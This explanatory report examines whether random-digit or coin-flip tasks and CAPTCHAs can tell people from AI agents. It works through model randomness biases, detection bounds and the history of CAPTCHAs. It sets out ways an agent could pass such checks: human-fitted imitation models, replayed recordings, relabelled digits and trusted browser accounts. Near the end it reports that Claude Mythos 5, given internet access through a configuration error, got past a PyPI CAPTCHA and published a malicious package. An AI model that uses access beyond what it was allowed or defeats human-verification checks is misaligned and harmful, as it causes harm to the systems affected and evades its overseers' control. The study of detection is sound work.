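GPT-3.5 avoided repeating digits, as people do, but to a much greater degree, with about one repeat in a thousand steps. People also slip into counting, whereas GPT-3.5 moved to a neighbouring digit less often than chance would predict. It used the digits almost equally, with each making up between 9.9% and 10.3% of the total. Its series look like the result of applying rules against patterns without lapses.

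*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) reports a similar mixture in coin flips. The researchers asked six models for sequences of 20 flips and compared stretches of eight with earlier human data. Even at high temperatures, most models switched between heads and tails about five times out of a possible seven in each stretch, a rate of about 0.7, compared with about 0.6 for people. The models also avoided long runs more strongly than people do.

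Over 94% of the models' sequences began with heads. Van Koevering and Kleinberg put the figure for people at 80%, but it depends on the experiment. In the online study by Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 57% of people's sequences began with heads.

Some of the models' habits were hard to mistake for a person's. Llama 3 began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads. It alternated between heads and tails 65% of the time when it put spaces between the letters, but only 38% of the time when it didn't, so its flips came in streaks. Leaving out the spaces would presumably not have that effect on a person. The models also differed greatly from one another. When a program tried to predict each flip from the seven before it, its average squared error was 0.149 for Llama 3 and 0.248 for the later Llama 3.1, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin and just over 0.24 for people.

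Van Koevering and Kleinberg found few coin-flip sequences from which the models could have copied human mistakes. They found none of ten or more flips in a million documents from the web and Wikipedia, and only 13 on a statistics forum. The models also alternated too much when the prompt described a random walk or the assignment of patients to treatments and never mentioned coins. They may have learned a general idea of what randomness looks like, perhaps from the many things people have written about it, but nobody has shown this.

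The models in these two comparisons, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are outdated, so their exact rates are a poor guide to the agents a website might meet today. Gemini 2.5 Pro still avoided recent digits, however, which suggests that this error, at least, is not limited to early models. Irrelevant changes in wording also affect newer models. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 spread its answers almost evenly when the researchers asked in English for a number from −10 to 10, but that spread collapsed completely when they asked in Chinese.

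Models and people are also alike in that both can describe randomness and still fail to produce it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that GPT-4o's answers in separate calls were at an average distance of 0.52 from the requested distributions. When the researchers asked it to write down the probabilities instead, the distance was 0.03. Statisticians have the same trouble, but unlike models, they have no sampler to draw their answers.

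### Each model has its own habits

A program can recognise a language model by its attempts at randomness, much as Schulz, Baier and colleagues could match two series from the same person. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, asked models for random sequences of two symbols, either 0 and 1 or arbitrary words such as "car" and "sun". They converted the sequences to bits and used the NIST randomness tests to describe how each one failed, rather than whether it passed. They then trained a classifier to identify the model from these failures.

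The collection contained 237 versions of 25 models, many of which differed only in temperature or instructions. The classifier identified the right version from 32 answers 77% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) reports that the classifier's accuracy from a single answer is below 70%, and tries to improve on that with series of whole numbers.

Richardeau and colleagues explain this by examining the model's probabilities for the two options at each step. For most pairs of words, these were within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the steps. At the other steps, one option was more than twice as likely as the other, so the choice was largely determined before sampling. The probabilities depended on the model's training, instructions and settings, so the sequences differ between versions.

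The classifier did much worse with unseen versions. When these made up 10% of the collection, it flagged 41% of them as unknown, and 77% of its flags were wrong. This is a serious limitation for recognising agents, because new models appear constantly and an operator can change the instructions at any time. Richardeau and colleagues also tested FLIPS only on models, so their accuracy figures do not show how often it would mistake a person for a model.

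### Tools and retraining

All these errors come from models that have to make up their own numbers. Gu and colleagues also told Gemini models that they could write and run code. The models wrote sensible programs that called Python's random number generator, but at first the numbers still came out wrong. The system that ran the code had apparently started the generator from the same value, or seed, each time, so every new program got the same number.

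The remedy was to tell the model to take the seed from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did this reliably and sampled correctly, while Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left this step out. Gu and colleagues suggest that a developer could avoid the problem altogether by keeping one generator running between calls.

A model can choose randomly without running code if it is given a random number. Gu and colleagues gave a model the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. The model multiplied 0.639 by 7 to get about 4.5, which falls in the fifth of seven equal intervals, so it chose the fifth colour, purple. With a new random number for each call, Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more passed a test for choosing evenly among ten digits. Drawing numbers from a bell curve required at least 8 billion parameters, because the arithmetic is harder.

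Developers can also train a model to produce better probabilities. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) calculated the correct probability of each next token. For example, a model that writes numbers digit by digit and must choose evenly from 1 to 20 should start with the digit 1 in 55% of cases, because 11 of the 20 numbers begin with it. They trained 12 models to match such targets for 24 kinds of distribution, then tested them on 12 other kinds. The typical error fell to between a quarter and a half of its original size. Training the models on numbers that a program had drawn from the right distribution worked about as well. Some models became worse at arithmetic as a result.

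Arabi and colleagues solved the problem with scoring answers one by one. They have a model answer the same request many times, and give each answer a higher reward the rarer it is among the other attempts. The reward is twice the difference between the probability an answer should have and its share of the other attempts. Suppose the model is imitating a fair coin and 80% of the other attempts are heads. Another heads gets a reward of 2 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.6, and a tails gets 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = +0.6, so training makes tails more likely.

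One to three hours of training on a specialised chip improved a small model considerably but did not make it accurate. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, still about eight times too high. On kinds of distribution not used in training, the model's median distance from the target was still 0.38 after Arabi and colleagues subtracted the distance expected from chance alone.

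So far, retraining has reduced the errors, while a properly seeded random number generator removes all of them, including those that models share with people. An agent that uses one will repeat a digit one time in ten and will sometimes produce five heads in a row, which few people would do.

Retraining is more flexible, because the target distribution doesn't have to be even. A developer could use the human figures to train a model to answer 7 in 28.4% of cases. That would reproduce how often people choose each number when asked once, but not how one person orders a long series, counting and avoiding repeats, because Baldelli's and Arabi's groups trained their models on single draws. To reproduce that order, a developer would need records of whole human series, or a program with the human habits written into it.

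## Could a request for random digits or coin flips tell a person from an agent?

A website could ask a visitor to press two keys as if tossing a coin, and count how often the choice changes from one press to the next. Suppose that people change on 60% of steps, and that the agent uses a fair random source, which changes on 50%. The 60% is a reasonable summary of the older experiments, for which Falk and Konold list averages from 56% to 61% in series of 10 to 300 items. A simple estimate of how much evidence a coin flip can provide also assumes that everyone has the same rate and that each step is independent of the last, though neither is true.

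### How much one flip is worth

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a person produced it, divided by its probability if the fair source did. A change has a ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which slightly favours a person, and a repeat has a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which slightly favours the fair source. For a whole series, we multiply the ratios of its steps. Ten typical human steps contain six changes and four repeats, so a person is only 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22 times as likely as a fair source to produce them.

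Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms the unit of evidence is the nat, and an average human step contributes

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020 nats.

Each step from a person gives an average of 0.02014 nats of evidence. This is about 0.03 bits, the amount by which a human flip falls short of a full bit of entropy. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100 ≈ 4.605 nats, so the average evidence from a person reaches those odds after about 4.605 / 0.02014 ≈ 229 steps, or 230 key presses.

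Making 230 presses takes almost six minutes at one press every second and a half, a pace that psychologists have used, and about two minutes at two presses a second. Psychologists can pay people to do this, but a shop that required it would probably lose customers.

If the site stopped everyone after 229 steps and chose the likelier source, it would still misjudge about 7% of people and 6% of fair sources. It would classify anyone with fewer than 127 changes as a program. The site could instead let each visitor continue until the odds reached 100 to 1 either way. It would then be wrong at most about once in a hundred, and the average test would still take close to 229 steps, but some visitors would have to press keys for far longer.

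The calculation also starts from even odds. If only 1% of visitors are agents, the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a person. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 in favour of an agent then requires a likelihood ratio of 9,900, which takes about 450 steps.

The human rate matters even more. Halving the gap between that rate and the coin's 50% roughly quadruples the number of steps. The test needs 189 steps at a human rate of 61%, 638 at 56%, and about 3,200 at 52.7%, the rate Kleinberg and colleagues found online. A test designed for a human rate of 60% treats any rate below 55% as evidence of a program, so the average participant in that study would tend to fail it.

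### Digits carry more evidence

People can show more habits when they choose among ten digits than when they choose between heads and tails. For example, 70% of the human series of 25 digits that Grigoriev mentions had no immediate repeat, compared with 8% of random ones. A series without a repeat is therefore almost 9 times as likely to come from a person as from a random source, and a series with one is about a third as likely. On average, this one habit gives 1.2 nats of evidence from 25 digits, as much as 59 steps of coin flipping.

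Angelike and Musch compared dozens of measures to find out which best separate human from random series. They had 830 people each click 200 digits from 1 to 9 on a three-by-three grid, one at each beat of a metronome. They took another 830 series of the same length from a service that turns atmospheric radio noise into numbers. For each measure, they fitted a simple statistical rule to part of the data and counted how often it correctly identified the remaining series as human or random, which guessing would do half the time.

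| Measure | What it captures | Correct with 20 digits | Correct with 200 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median repetition gap | How many steps pass before a digit returns | Close to 90% | 94% |
| Algorithmic complexity | How rarely simple programs would produce each stretch of ten digits | Close to 90% | 94% |
| Phi index | How often a digit returns three places later | Lower | 96% |
| Coupon score | How many digits it takes for all nine to appear | Lower | 92% |
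| Block entropy | How evenly the series uses short groups of digits | Near chance | Up to 89% |
| Redundancy | How evenly the series uses single digits | 78% | 44% |

The most successful measures all detect that people wait too long before reusing a digit. In a random series drawn from nine digits, a digit returns within six steps about half the time, and it takes about 25 digits on average for all nine to appear. People use all nine sooner. This habit also explains why people scored higher than the atmospheric noise on algorithmic complexity. A stretch of ten digits that includes all nine counts as very complex, although it is a sign of someone cycling through the options.

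Redundancy works only on short series, where people use the digits too evenly, because random series become more even as they get longer. Block entropy needs at least 100 digits. Earlier experiments found that people tend to count up or down, but that tendency was almost useless here.

Twenty digits take 30 seconds at the metronome's pace. Close to 90% accuracy is much better than the 67% expected from 20 coin flips under the assumptions above, but if the errors are equal in both directions, a rule that is right 90% of the time gives a likelihood ratio of only 9. Each rule used only one measure, so combining several might improve on this. The figures also come from a cooperative group. Angelike and Musch turned away 181 people who failed simple questions about the instructions, and later excluded another 21, including someone who gave the same answer 50 times in a row.

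### Four ways for an agent to answer

Angelike and Musch repeated their analysis with an ordinary pseudo-random generator in place of the atmospheric noise, and the results hardly changed. So a request for digits can expose an agent that calls such a generator, because its digits are too random to pass for a person's.

An untreated language model might pass as human faster than a person would. Most of the models that Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested switched between heads and tails at roughly 70% of steps. A test that only compares people with a fair coin would treat the extra switches as evidence that the model is human. On average, the model would reach 100 to 1 odds of being human after 76 steps, three times as fast as a person.

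The site would need about 204 steps to tell people from a model whose answer changes at 70% of steps, but other models have other rates, and Llama 3.1's flips were close to a fair coin's. The wording of the request might help. People begin with heads 87% of the time when the instructions mention heads first and 67% when they mention tails first, while Qwen 2.5 began with heads 47% of the time when heads came first and 91% when tails did. But each request yields only one opening flip, so this is weak evidence about a single visitor, and the next version of the model may behave differently.

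Digits have the same problem. In Harrison's comparison, GPT-3.5 avoided repeats even more than people did, so a test that looks for too few repeats would classify the model as human. The site could also reject series with almost no repeats, but if the series were short, this would also reject most people.

A programmer could instead fit a simple model to human series. For the coin test this takes one line of code, which changes sides with a probability of 0.6. Every likelihood ratio is then 0.6/0.6 or 0.4/0.4, which is 1, so even a million steps would provide no evidence. More detailed models are already in print. Fudenberg and colleagues adapted one by the economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos, in which the probability of heads is

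0.5 − α(x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …).

Here x₁ is +1 if the last flip was heads and −1 if it was tails, x₂ does the same for the flip before that, and so on. The number α sets how strongly earlier flips bias the next one toward the opposite result, and δ sets how fast their influence fades. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the probability of heads is 0.45 after tails then heads, and 0.35 after two heads.

This model captured only 14% of what is predictable about people's next flip, so a defender with better data could still find a difference, but an attacker can use better data too. Kleinberg and colleagues' 21,975 strings are enough to estimate how often people produce each of the 256 possible strings of eight flips. A program that draws strings at those rates reproduces the human pattern, apart from small errors in the estimates, even if its author doesn't understand why people behave that way.

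The easiest approach for an agent is to replay one of a stored collection of human series. A recording contains every human habit, including any that psychologists have not noticed. The site can catch reuse by storing past answers and rejecting exact copies. This makes sense for 20 digits from 1 to 9, which allow over 10¹⁹ different series, but not for eight coin flips, because different people will often give the same series.

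An attacker could disguise a copied sequence by swapping digits throughout, such as all the 3s and 8s. The repetition gap and the coupon score would stay the same because they depend only on where digits recur. There are 362,880 ways to relabel nine digits. Relabeling would disrupt people's preferences for particular digits and their tendency to count, so a site could check for those, but counting was a poor signal in Angelike and Musch's data.

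Recordings are also cheap. Angelike and Musch paid each participant 50 euro cents, plus a chance of a €5 bonus, for 200 digits and some questionnaires. Each recording can be cut into ten series of 20 digits, which works out to about five cents per series.

### The limit for any detector

A fitted model and a store of recordings succeed for the same mathematical reason. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains it for essays, but the argument applies equally to digits. Suppose that people and agents are equally common, and that a detector knows exactly how likely each is to produce every possible series. The best it can do is to name the likelier source each time. It is then wrong whenever the less likely source produced the series, so each possible series adds half of the smaller of its two probabilities to the error rate. Adding these up gives

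smallest possible error = (1 − TV)/2,

where TV is the total variation distance between the series that people produce and those that agents produce. No detector can therefore be right more often than (1 + TV)/2.

For a single step of the coin test, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, so the best detector is right 55% of the time. For strings of eight flips, Kleinberg and colleagues' results put the TV between people and a fair coin at no more than about 0.18, so the best detector is right at most about 59% of the time. If the agent copies the human distribution perfectly, TV is 0 and no detector can do better than guessing. A detector can always be right only if TV is 1, which means that agents never produce a series that a person might.

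An imitator can be hard to detect even if its copy is imperfect. By Pinsker's inequality, which *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) applies to AI-written text, TV is at most the square root of half the average evidence in nats. If a whole human series provides on average 0.02 nats of evidence that it did not come from the imitator, TV is at most 0.1, so again no detector can be right more than 55% of the time.

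Schnell emphasises that the overlap is a property of the data, not the detector. A better detector can get closer to the limit set by that overlap, but the site can change the limit only by observing something else.

### What the defender can change

The site could ask for more digits. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that more samples help whenever human and AI output still differ. If δ is the total variation distance between the two for one sample, the number of independent samples needed grows as 1/δ². With δ = 0.1, the best possible AUC is about 0.6 from one sample and approaches 1 as samples accumulate. The paper's example is a social media account, which a platform can judge by its many posts.

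A website has much less evidence to work with. Suppose an imitator changes sides at 59% of steps when people do so at 60%. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about 22,000 steps, or three hours at two presses a second. Even that would not be enough, because people differ from one another by far more than one percentage point. If the imitator matches people exactly, δ is 0 and a longer sequence doesn't help.

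Patterns that span several choices are more promising against a crude imitator. Kleinberg and colleagues' participants were especially likely to continue a pattern such as tails, heads, tails, and a program that copies only how often people switch overall would miss this. When the researchers tried to tell people's strings from a coin's, a small decision tree with two parameters achieved 53% of the possible improvement over guessing, and a larger one achieved 81%. Towse and Neil (1998) point out in *Analyzing human random generation behavior* that a test can find only particular kinds of order, so there is always another pattern to try.

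But a table of human frequencies needs an entry for every possible series, which means 256 for eight flips and 65,536 for sixteen, and nobody could fill one for 20 digits. For longer series, the defender has to rely on a model of human behaviour, as the programmer of an imitator does. An attacker with recordings doesn't need a model, because the recordings already contain patterns of every length.

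A game that responds to the player is a better defence against recordings, because a recorded series cannot change in response to the site's later moves. Schnell contrasts a finished essay with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which the questioner can choose each question based on the previous answers.

For example, the site could try to guess each key press before the visitor makes it. In The Magnet's *take this online test*, such a program correctly guessed 71% of the writer's presses, but only 44% when the writer copied numbers from a random generator. This was one person's trial, though the result is close to the roughly 70% reported for Aaronson's program. If the program correctly guesses 70% of people's presses and 50% of those from a fair random source, 56 guesses are enough for odds of 100 to 1. That is a quarter of the length of the fixed test, but the program first needs time to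 learn the visitor's habits.

A game also gives people a reason to become less predictable. The students in Wong and colleagues' study did so while playing rock-paper-scissors against a computer, but Kleinberg and colleagues found that players of a rock-paper-scissors app on Facebook remained partly predictable from their earlier choices. A site would have to test whether people stay predictable in its own game.

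A programmer can also write a program that imitates a human player. Shannon's machine modelled its opponent by what they did in eight situations, so a basic imitator needs only eight probabilities, which the programmer can estimate from records of people playing. The site could keep inventing new games for which the attacker has no records, but it would have no records either, so it would have to recruit people to play each game before it could recognise a human player.

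The site could also ask for random digits without revealing what it measures. This helps against a fitted model, which may reproduce only the habits its author thought of. But many of the habits a site might measure are already published. Grigoriev's review alone lists ten, along with 14 measures of them. An attacker who can see which attempts pass could also work out what the site accepts by submitting many different series. Secrecy doesn't help against recordings, because they match the hidden features as well as the known ones.

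### People who would look like programs

One of the people Angelike and Musch excluded had reported using a ten-sided die. A website would not have that report, and it could not tell this person from an agent using a random number generator by analysing the digits, because a fair die produces the same distribution. Kleinberg and colleagues tried to prevent such tricks by allowing only 30 seconds for each string of eight flips, but that is enough time to copy eight flips from an app.

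*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives a lower bound on how many people a detector must wrongly flag when some students write like a language model. If a share s of people have output distributions within a total variation distance δ of the agent's, a detector that catches a share β of agents must wrongly flag at least s × (β − δ) of all people.

For people who use dice, δ is 0 if the agent uses a fair generator. If dice users made up 2% of human visitors, a detector that caught 95% of these agents would also flag 95% of dice users, and so at least 1.9% of all human visitors. If the site instead guarantees that nobody, including dice users, has more than a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, it can catch at most 1% of these agents.

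Some people can produce random-looking sequences without a die. Neuringer's students, for example, learned through practice to match a random generator on the measures they were shown. In Angelike and Musch's experiment, people who had studied probability or had more education tended to produce more random sequences than others, though still less random than atmospheric noise. Angelike and Musch also cite earlier research in which this ability peaked at age 25 and declined more steeply from around 60. A single threshold for all ages might therefore wrongly flag young adults as agents more often than older people.

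Illness and disability can also change the pattern. Grigoriev cites studies in which autistic people repeated themselves and cycled through the options more than others did, while people with aphasia, a language disorder, cycled less than healthy people. Since the most successful measures rely on people cycling through the options, a person with aphasia might be more likely to fail the test because they are better at the task.

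## Why did CAPTCHAs move from puzzles to behaviour?

Websites have used tests to keep programs out since the late 1990s. Each test relied on a task programs could not yet do, such as reading distorted letters, and became much less useful once they could. Most sites that use such a test now rely on a score that software computes in the background. The most widely used score seems to depend mainly on the visitor's browser and account, although these scores have a reputation for measuring human behaviour.

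### A test built on an unsolved problem

In November 1999, the technology site Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school for computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own program. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000.

In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues used the example of an online poll to show why websites need to tell people from programs. They defined a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people pass and current programs fail. They could not prove that no program would ever pass such a test, because they regarded the human brain as a program that already does.

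Von Ahn and colleagues borrowed an approach from cryptography. Some encryption is safe only as long as nobody finds a fast way to factor large numbers, and cryptographers assume nobody will because many people have tried and failed. Similarly, von Ahn and colleagues based their CAPTCHAs on problems that AI researchers had failed to solve. They called this a "win-win situation" because either the test would keep programs out of websites or someone would break it and thereby advance AI.

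Their formal definition requires that at least a share α of people pass the test with a probability above β, and that any program that passes with a probability above η provide a way to solve a hard AI problem. "Hard" means only that no current program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree a solution is difficult to find. The paper acknowledges that many of those researchers expected programs to solve all such problems eventually.

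In principle, a site can tell people from programs even if their pass rates differ only slightly, because it can repeat the test. A program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time. But the number of repetitions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the pass rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the tests each person must take.

Von Ahn and colleagues also ruled out tests that depend on a secret. They assumed that an attacker knows exactly how the test works and lacks only the random choices behind each puzzle. If a test took its paragraphs from a secret book, for example, someone who got hold of the book could pass without advancing AI.

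### Distorted text and image grids

The search engine AltaVista introduced the first practical test of this kind in 1997, to stop bots from submitting web pages. Visitors had to read slightly distorted characters. The test worked well, although its designers meant it only to defeat the character-recognition software then on sale. Yahoo later used a distorted-word test by von Ahn's group against bots that opened thousands of email accounts a minute. In 2007, researchers at Carnegie Mellon launched reCAPTCHA, which took its words from scanned books, and Google bought it two years later.

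Distorted text failed much as the win-win argument suggests, through useful work on machine vision. Google researchers reported in 2014 that a program they had developed to read house numbers in street photographs could also read the hardest reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy.

Google moved on to image grids in the same year. Visitors see a set of pictures and click on those that contain, say, a bus. The test relied on people's ability to recognise objects, which programs were also acquiring. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, cite an early attack on these grids that succeeded 70% of the time. Some of that success came from the grids reusing images rather than from progress in AI.

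Sites also need an alternative for people who can't see the pictures, and they usually offer a recording of spoken words or digits. Ousat and colleagues note that ordinary speech-recognition software could solve these recordings. A program can choose whichever version is easier, so offering audio also weakened the protection that the images gave.

General-purpose models have since made special programs largely unnecessary for solving the grids. The United Nations University describes a publicly available tool that uses a vision model to pick the right tiles in two or three seconds.

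### People for hire

An attacker can also pay a solver service to pass the test. The service takes puzzles from the attacker's program, solves them with workers, software or both, and returns the proof the website needs. When a worker solves the puzzle, the test correctly detects a person, but that person is not the visitor.

Ousat and colleagues at Florida International University tested seven such services on websites they had set up, with 100 trials for each combination of service and test. All seven passed reCAPTCHA's puzzles every time. Only two accepted puzzles from hCaptcha, a competitor. Both solved all the easier ones, while on the harder ones one service succeeded in 58% of trials and the other in 100%. The services charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 puzzles.

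Customers can't see whether a person or software solves a puzzle, but the time it takes is a clue. Some services answered within ten seconds, which Ousat and colleagues take as a sign of automation. Others took 40 to 90 seconds, which would fit human workers. The easier hCaptcha puzzles took about 55 seconds. If a worker spent all that time on each puzzle, the customer would pay at most about 20 cents for an hour's work, so either the workers' pay is extremely low or the puzzles wait in a queue for much of that time.

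Solver services limit how well a puzzle can deter attackers. In *Explaining CAPTCHA*, Rijo (2026) describes the premise of the tests as economic, in that the task should take a person little effort but be expensive to do with software. However hard a puzzle is for software, an attacker never has to pay more than the price of hiring a person to solve it. Half a cent per puzzle might stop someone who posts millions of worthless comments, but it won't stop someone who is trying stolen passwords on bank accounts.

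### The box and the invisible score

Google introduced the "I'm not a robot" box in December 2014. A visitor clicks the box, software assesses the visit in the background, and an image grid appears only if the assessment is inconclusive. Many people therefore pass without solving anything. According to popular explanations, including Cloudflare's, they pass because of small irregularities in how they move the cursor to the box.

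The next version, reCAPTCHA v3, dropped the puzzle in 2018. It gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, with a default threshold of 0.5. The site decides how to handle a low score, and might refuse the visitor or ask for a code sent by text message. Cloudflare followed in 2022 with Turnstile, which shows at most a box to tick.

Puzzles were becoming less effective at stopping programs, but Ousat and colleagues think websites moved away from them more to avoid losing customers. Every puzzle drives some people away. Behaviour checks run in the background and can also continue throughout a visit, while a puzzle tests only one moment of it.

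Scores are now more common than puzzles. Ousat and colleagues checked the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites for the four best-known systems and found at least one of them on roughly 36,000. Of these sites, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, 25% the older reCAPTCHA with a checkbox or a hidden check, 5% Turnstile and 3% hCaptcha. More sites use these systems than the study found, because many put such tests only on their login and payment pages.

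An invisible score isn't a CAPTCHA by the 2003 definition. Google doesn't publish how it computes the score, so the method depends on a secret, and a program can get a good score without solving any problem in AI. The win-win argument therefore no longer applies, because somebody could learn to fool the score and defeat the website's protection without necessarily advancing science.

### What the score draws on

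An invisible score can use several kinds of information:

- **The browser:** its version and settings, the device it runs on, and any traces of software that is controlling it.
- **The network address:** where the visitor connects from, and whether earlier abuse came from the same address.
- **History:** cookies from earlier visits, and whether the browser is signed in to an account that someone has used for a long time.
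- **Movement:** how the visitor moves the mouse, types and scrolls.

Of movement, browser settings and account history, only movement has much to do with human variability. Browser settings don't depend on how steadily a person's hand moves, and a long history shows that someone has used the account before, but not who is using it now.

Systems also differ in what they check. According to UNU, Turnstile relies on browser details and small cryptographic puzzles that the browser solves automatically. This leaves little role for human behaviour. Roundtable, a competitor, reports in *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* that Google says reCAPTCHA v3 looks at mouse movements, typing and browsing history.

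Mouse movement seems to have influenced reCAPTCHA v3 scores, at least in the past. Ousat and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which programs learned to produce mouse movements that earned a passing score. One reached 97.4% in a simplified setting, and the other reached up to 99.6% after months of practice on the live system. The training should not have helped if movement had made no difference.

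But Ousat and colleagues found that an agent can do without such training. They tested two agents, keeping the way each clicked and typed the same and changing only the browser and account. reCAPTCHA v3 rejected both agents in all 20 trials each when they used a browser made for automation, a private window or a newly created account. It accepted them in at least 18 of 20 when the browser and account had a long record of ordinary use, and the remaining failures were the agents' own mistakes. The agents' behaviour had not changed, so it can't explain the difference.

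This is the clearest available evidence on how much the score depends on human variability, and it suggests very little dependence. It comes from small test websites with few visitors, where there may have been little behaviour to compare when calculating the score. The researchers could also reuse the trusted account for other agents at no measurable extra cost. Google might notice one account behind thousands of visits, but 20 trials would not reveal whether it does.

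The same design explains why solver services do badly against reCAPTCHA v3. The seven services got a passing score in only 23% of trials on average, and three never got one. A service can send back the solution to a puzzle, but the score depends on the visit itself, and the service's own browser has the wrong history. The invisible score therefore largely solved the problem of paid solvers, but it did so by checking the browser's history, which an agent can benefit from when it works in its user's own browser.

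### How well agents solve puzzles in 2026

Some CAPTCHAs still use puzzles, and their designers keep looking for tasks that agents find difficult. According to UNU, the company behind hCaptcha says its puzzles evolve "in lockstep" with AI. Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much scope designers still have to find such tasks.

In *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in June on ten kinds of puzzle, including sliders, jigsaws and icons to click in the right order. Each model saw the page, clicked or dragged, saw the result and continued until it submitted an answer or ran out of time.

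On uncluttered pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8%, GPT-5.4 70% and Qwen-Max only 9.4%. Four of the eight models read every distorted text correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reached 98% on puzzles that ask for all the images in a category, much like the familiar grids. The best result on the hardest task, clicking small icons in a given order, was 55.5%.

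Song and colleagues then made the pages more like real ones, with misleading buttons and other clutter, and the models did worse. They also succeeded less often when an answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle. The researchers set the rules for this themselves, and the benchmark leaves out most of the background checks that real websites run.

*HLL* was out of date within months. In November, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote in *TuringSpace* that agents had largely solved the existing CAPTCHA benchmarks. They built 125 new puzzles around spatial reasoning. In one, the player has to move a sofa around the corner of a corridor, turning it and trying again when it gets stuck. There is no time limit, and everything the player needs is on the screen. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that people and some of the models solved.

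| Type of puzzle | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where objects are in a scene | 97.3 | 72.0 | 62.7 | 37.3 |
| Imagining a rotation, fold or new viewpoint | 92.0 | 85.3 | 74.7 | 33.3 |
| Moving objects and correcting mistakes | 93.3 | 85.3 | 64.0 | 21.3 |
| Planning several moves ahead | 93.3 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 36.0 |
| Following changes over time | 94.7 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 32.0 |
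| All puzzles | 94.1 | 74.1 | 65.3 | 32.0 |

The gap between people and the best model is 43 points for puzzles that involve changes over time, but only 7 for puzzles that involve imagining rotations and folds. The strongest models failed mostly because they misread the screenshot. The models were also less consistent than people. GPT-6 Astra solved all three versions of the same puzzle in 58.4% of cases, compared with 84.8% for people.

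A website could try to turn an average gap of 20 points into a reliable test by setting each visitor several puzzles, as von Ahn and colleagues proposed. Suppose it picks puzzles at random from this collection and wants to admit 95% of people but only 5% of agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. If skill doesn't vary among people or among these agents, and each attempt is independent, visitors would have to do 33 puzzles and get no more than four wrong. People took an average of 33 seconds per puzzle, so the test would take them about 18 minutes. With a single puzzle, the site would admit 74% of these agents and turn away 6% of people.

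Using only the puzzles about changes over time would make the test much shorter. But when a website publishes a new kind of puzzle, attackers can practise it. A CAPTCHA needs a program that can produce endless new puzzles with their answers, because attackers could memorise a fixed set, and such a program is also an ideal source of training data. Ding and colleagues used theirs to train a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 solved examples, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. That is still far below people's success rate, but slightly above that of Kimi K3, the best downloadable model they had tested. They did not try the same training on a leading model.

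### The model that got stuck

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had great trouble with a CAPTCHA during a security exercise that became public in 2026. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. According to Anthropic, the model set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an account to do this, and the sign-up page had a CAPTCHA.

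In one puzzle, the model had to find the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly, doubting each answer, until the puzzle expired (Dellinger, 2026, *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*). Colin Fraser, a data scientist who read the transcript, wrote that about 95% of it was about CAPTCHAs. This is probably an exaggeration. The transcript has 1,022 pages (Capelouto, 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*), and the passages described in a TechCrunch article, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), add up to about 270.

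InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the model read a distorted text correctly but spent a long time comparing nearly identical crocodiles and frogs. Even after it learned to solve the picture puzzles, it took more than two minutes on each, and by then the website no longer accepted the answer. It eventually got through once it worked faster. Anthropic confirms that the model registered an account and published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed.

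The CAPTCHA delayed the model for a long time but didn't stop it, and part of the difficulty was speed, which tends to improve. This was also a single run, and Anthropic already had a newer version of the model when it published its analysis. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) contrasts the case with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of a game made of mock CAPTCHAs, and concludes that it is hard to know what to believe. The results from *TuringSpace*, two months later, are fairly consistent with both accounts, since the best models solve most hard puzzles but still fail on some that people find easy.

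### What deployed systems catch

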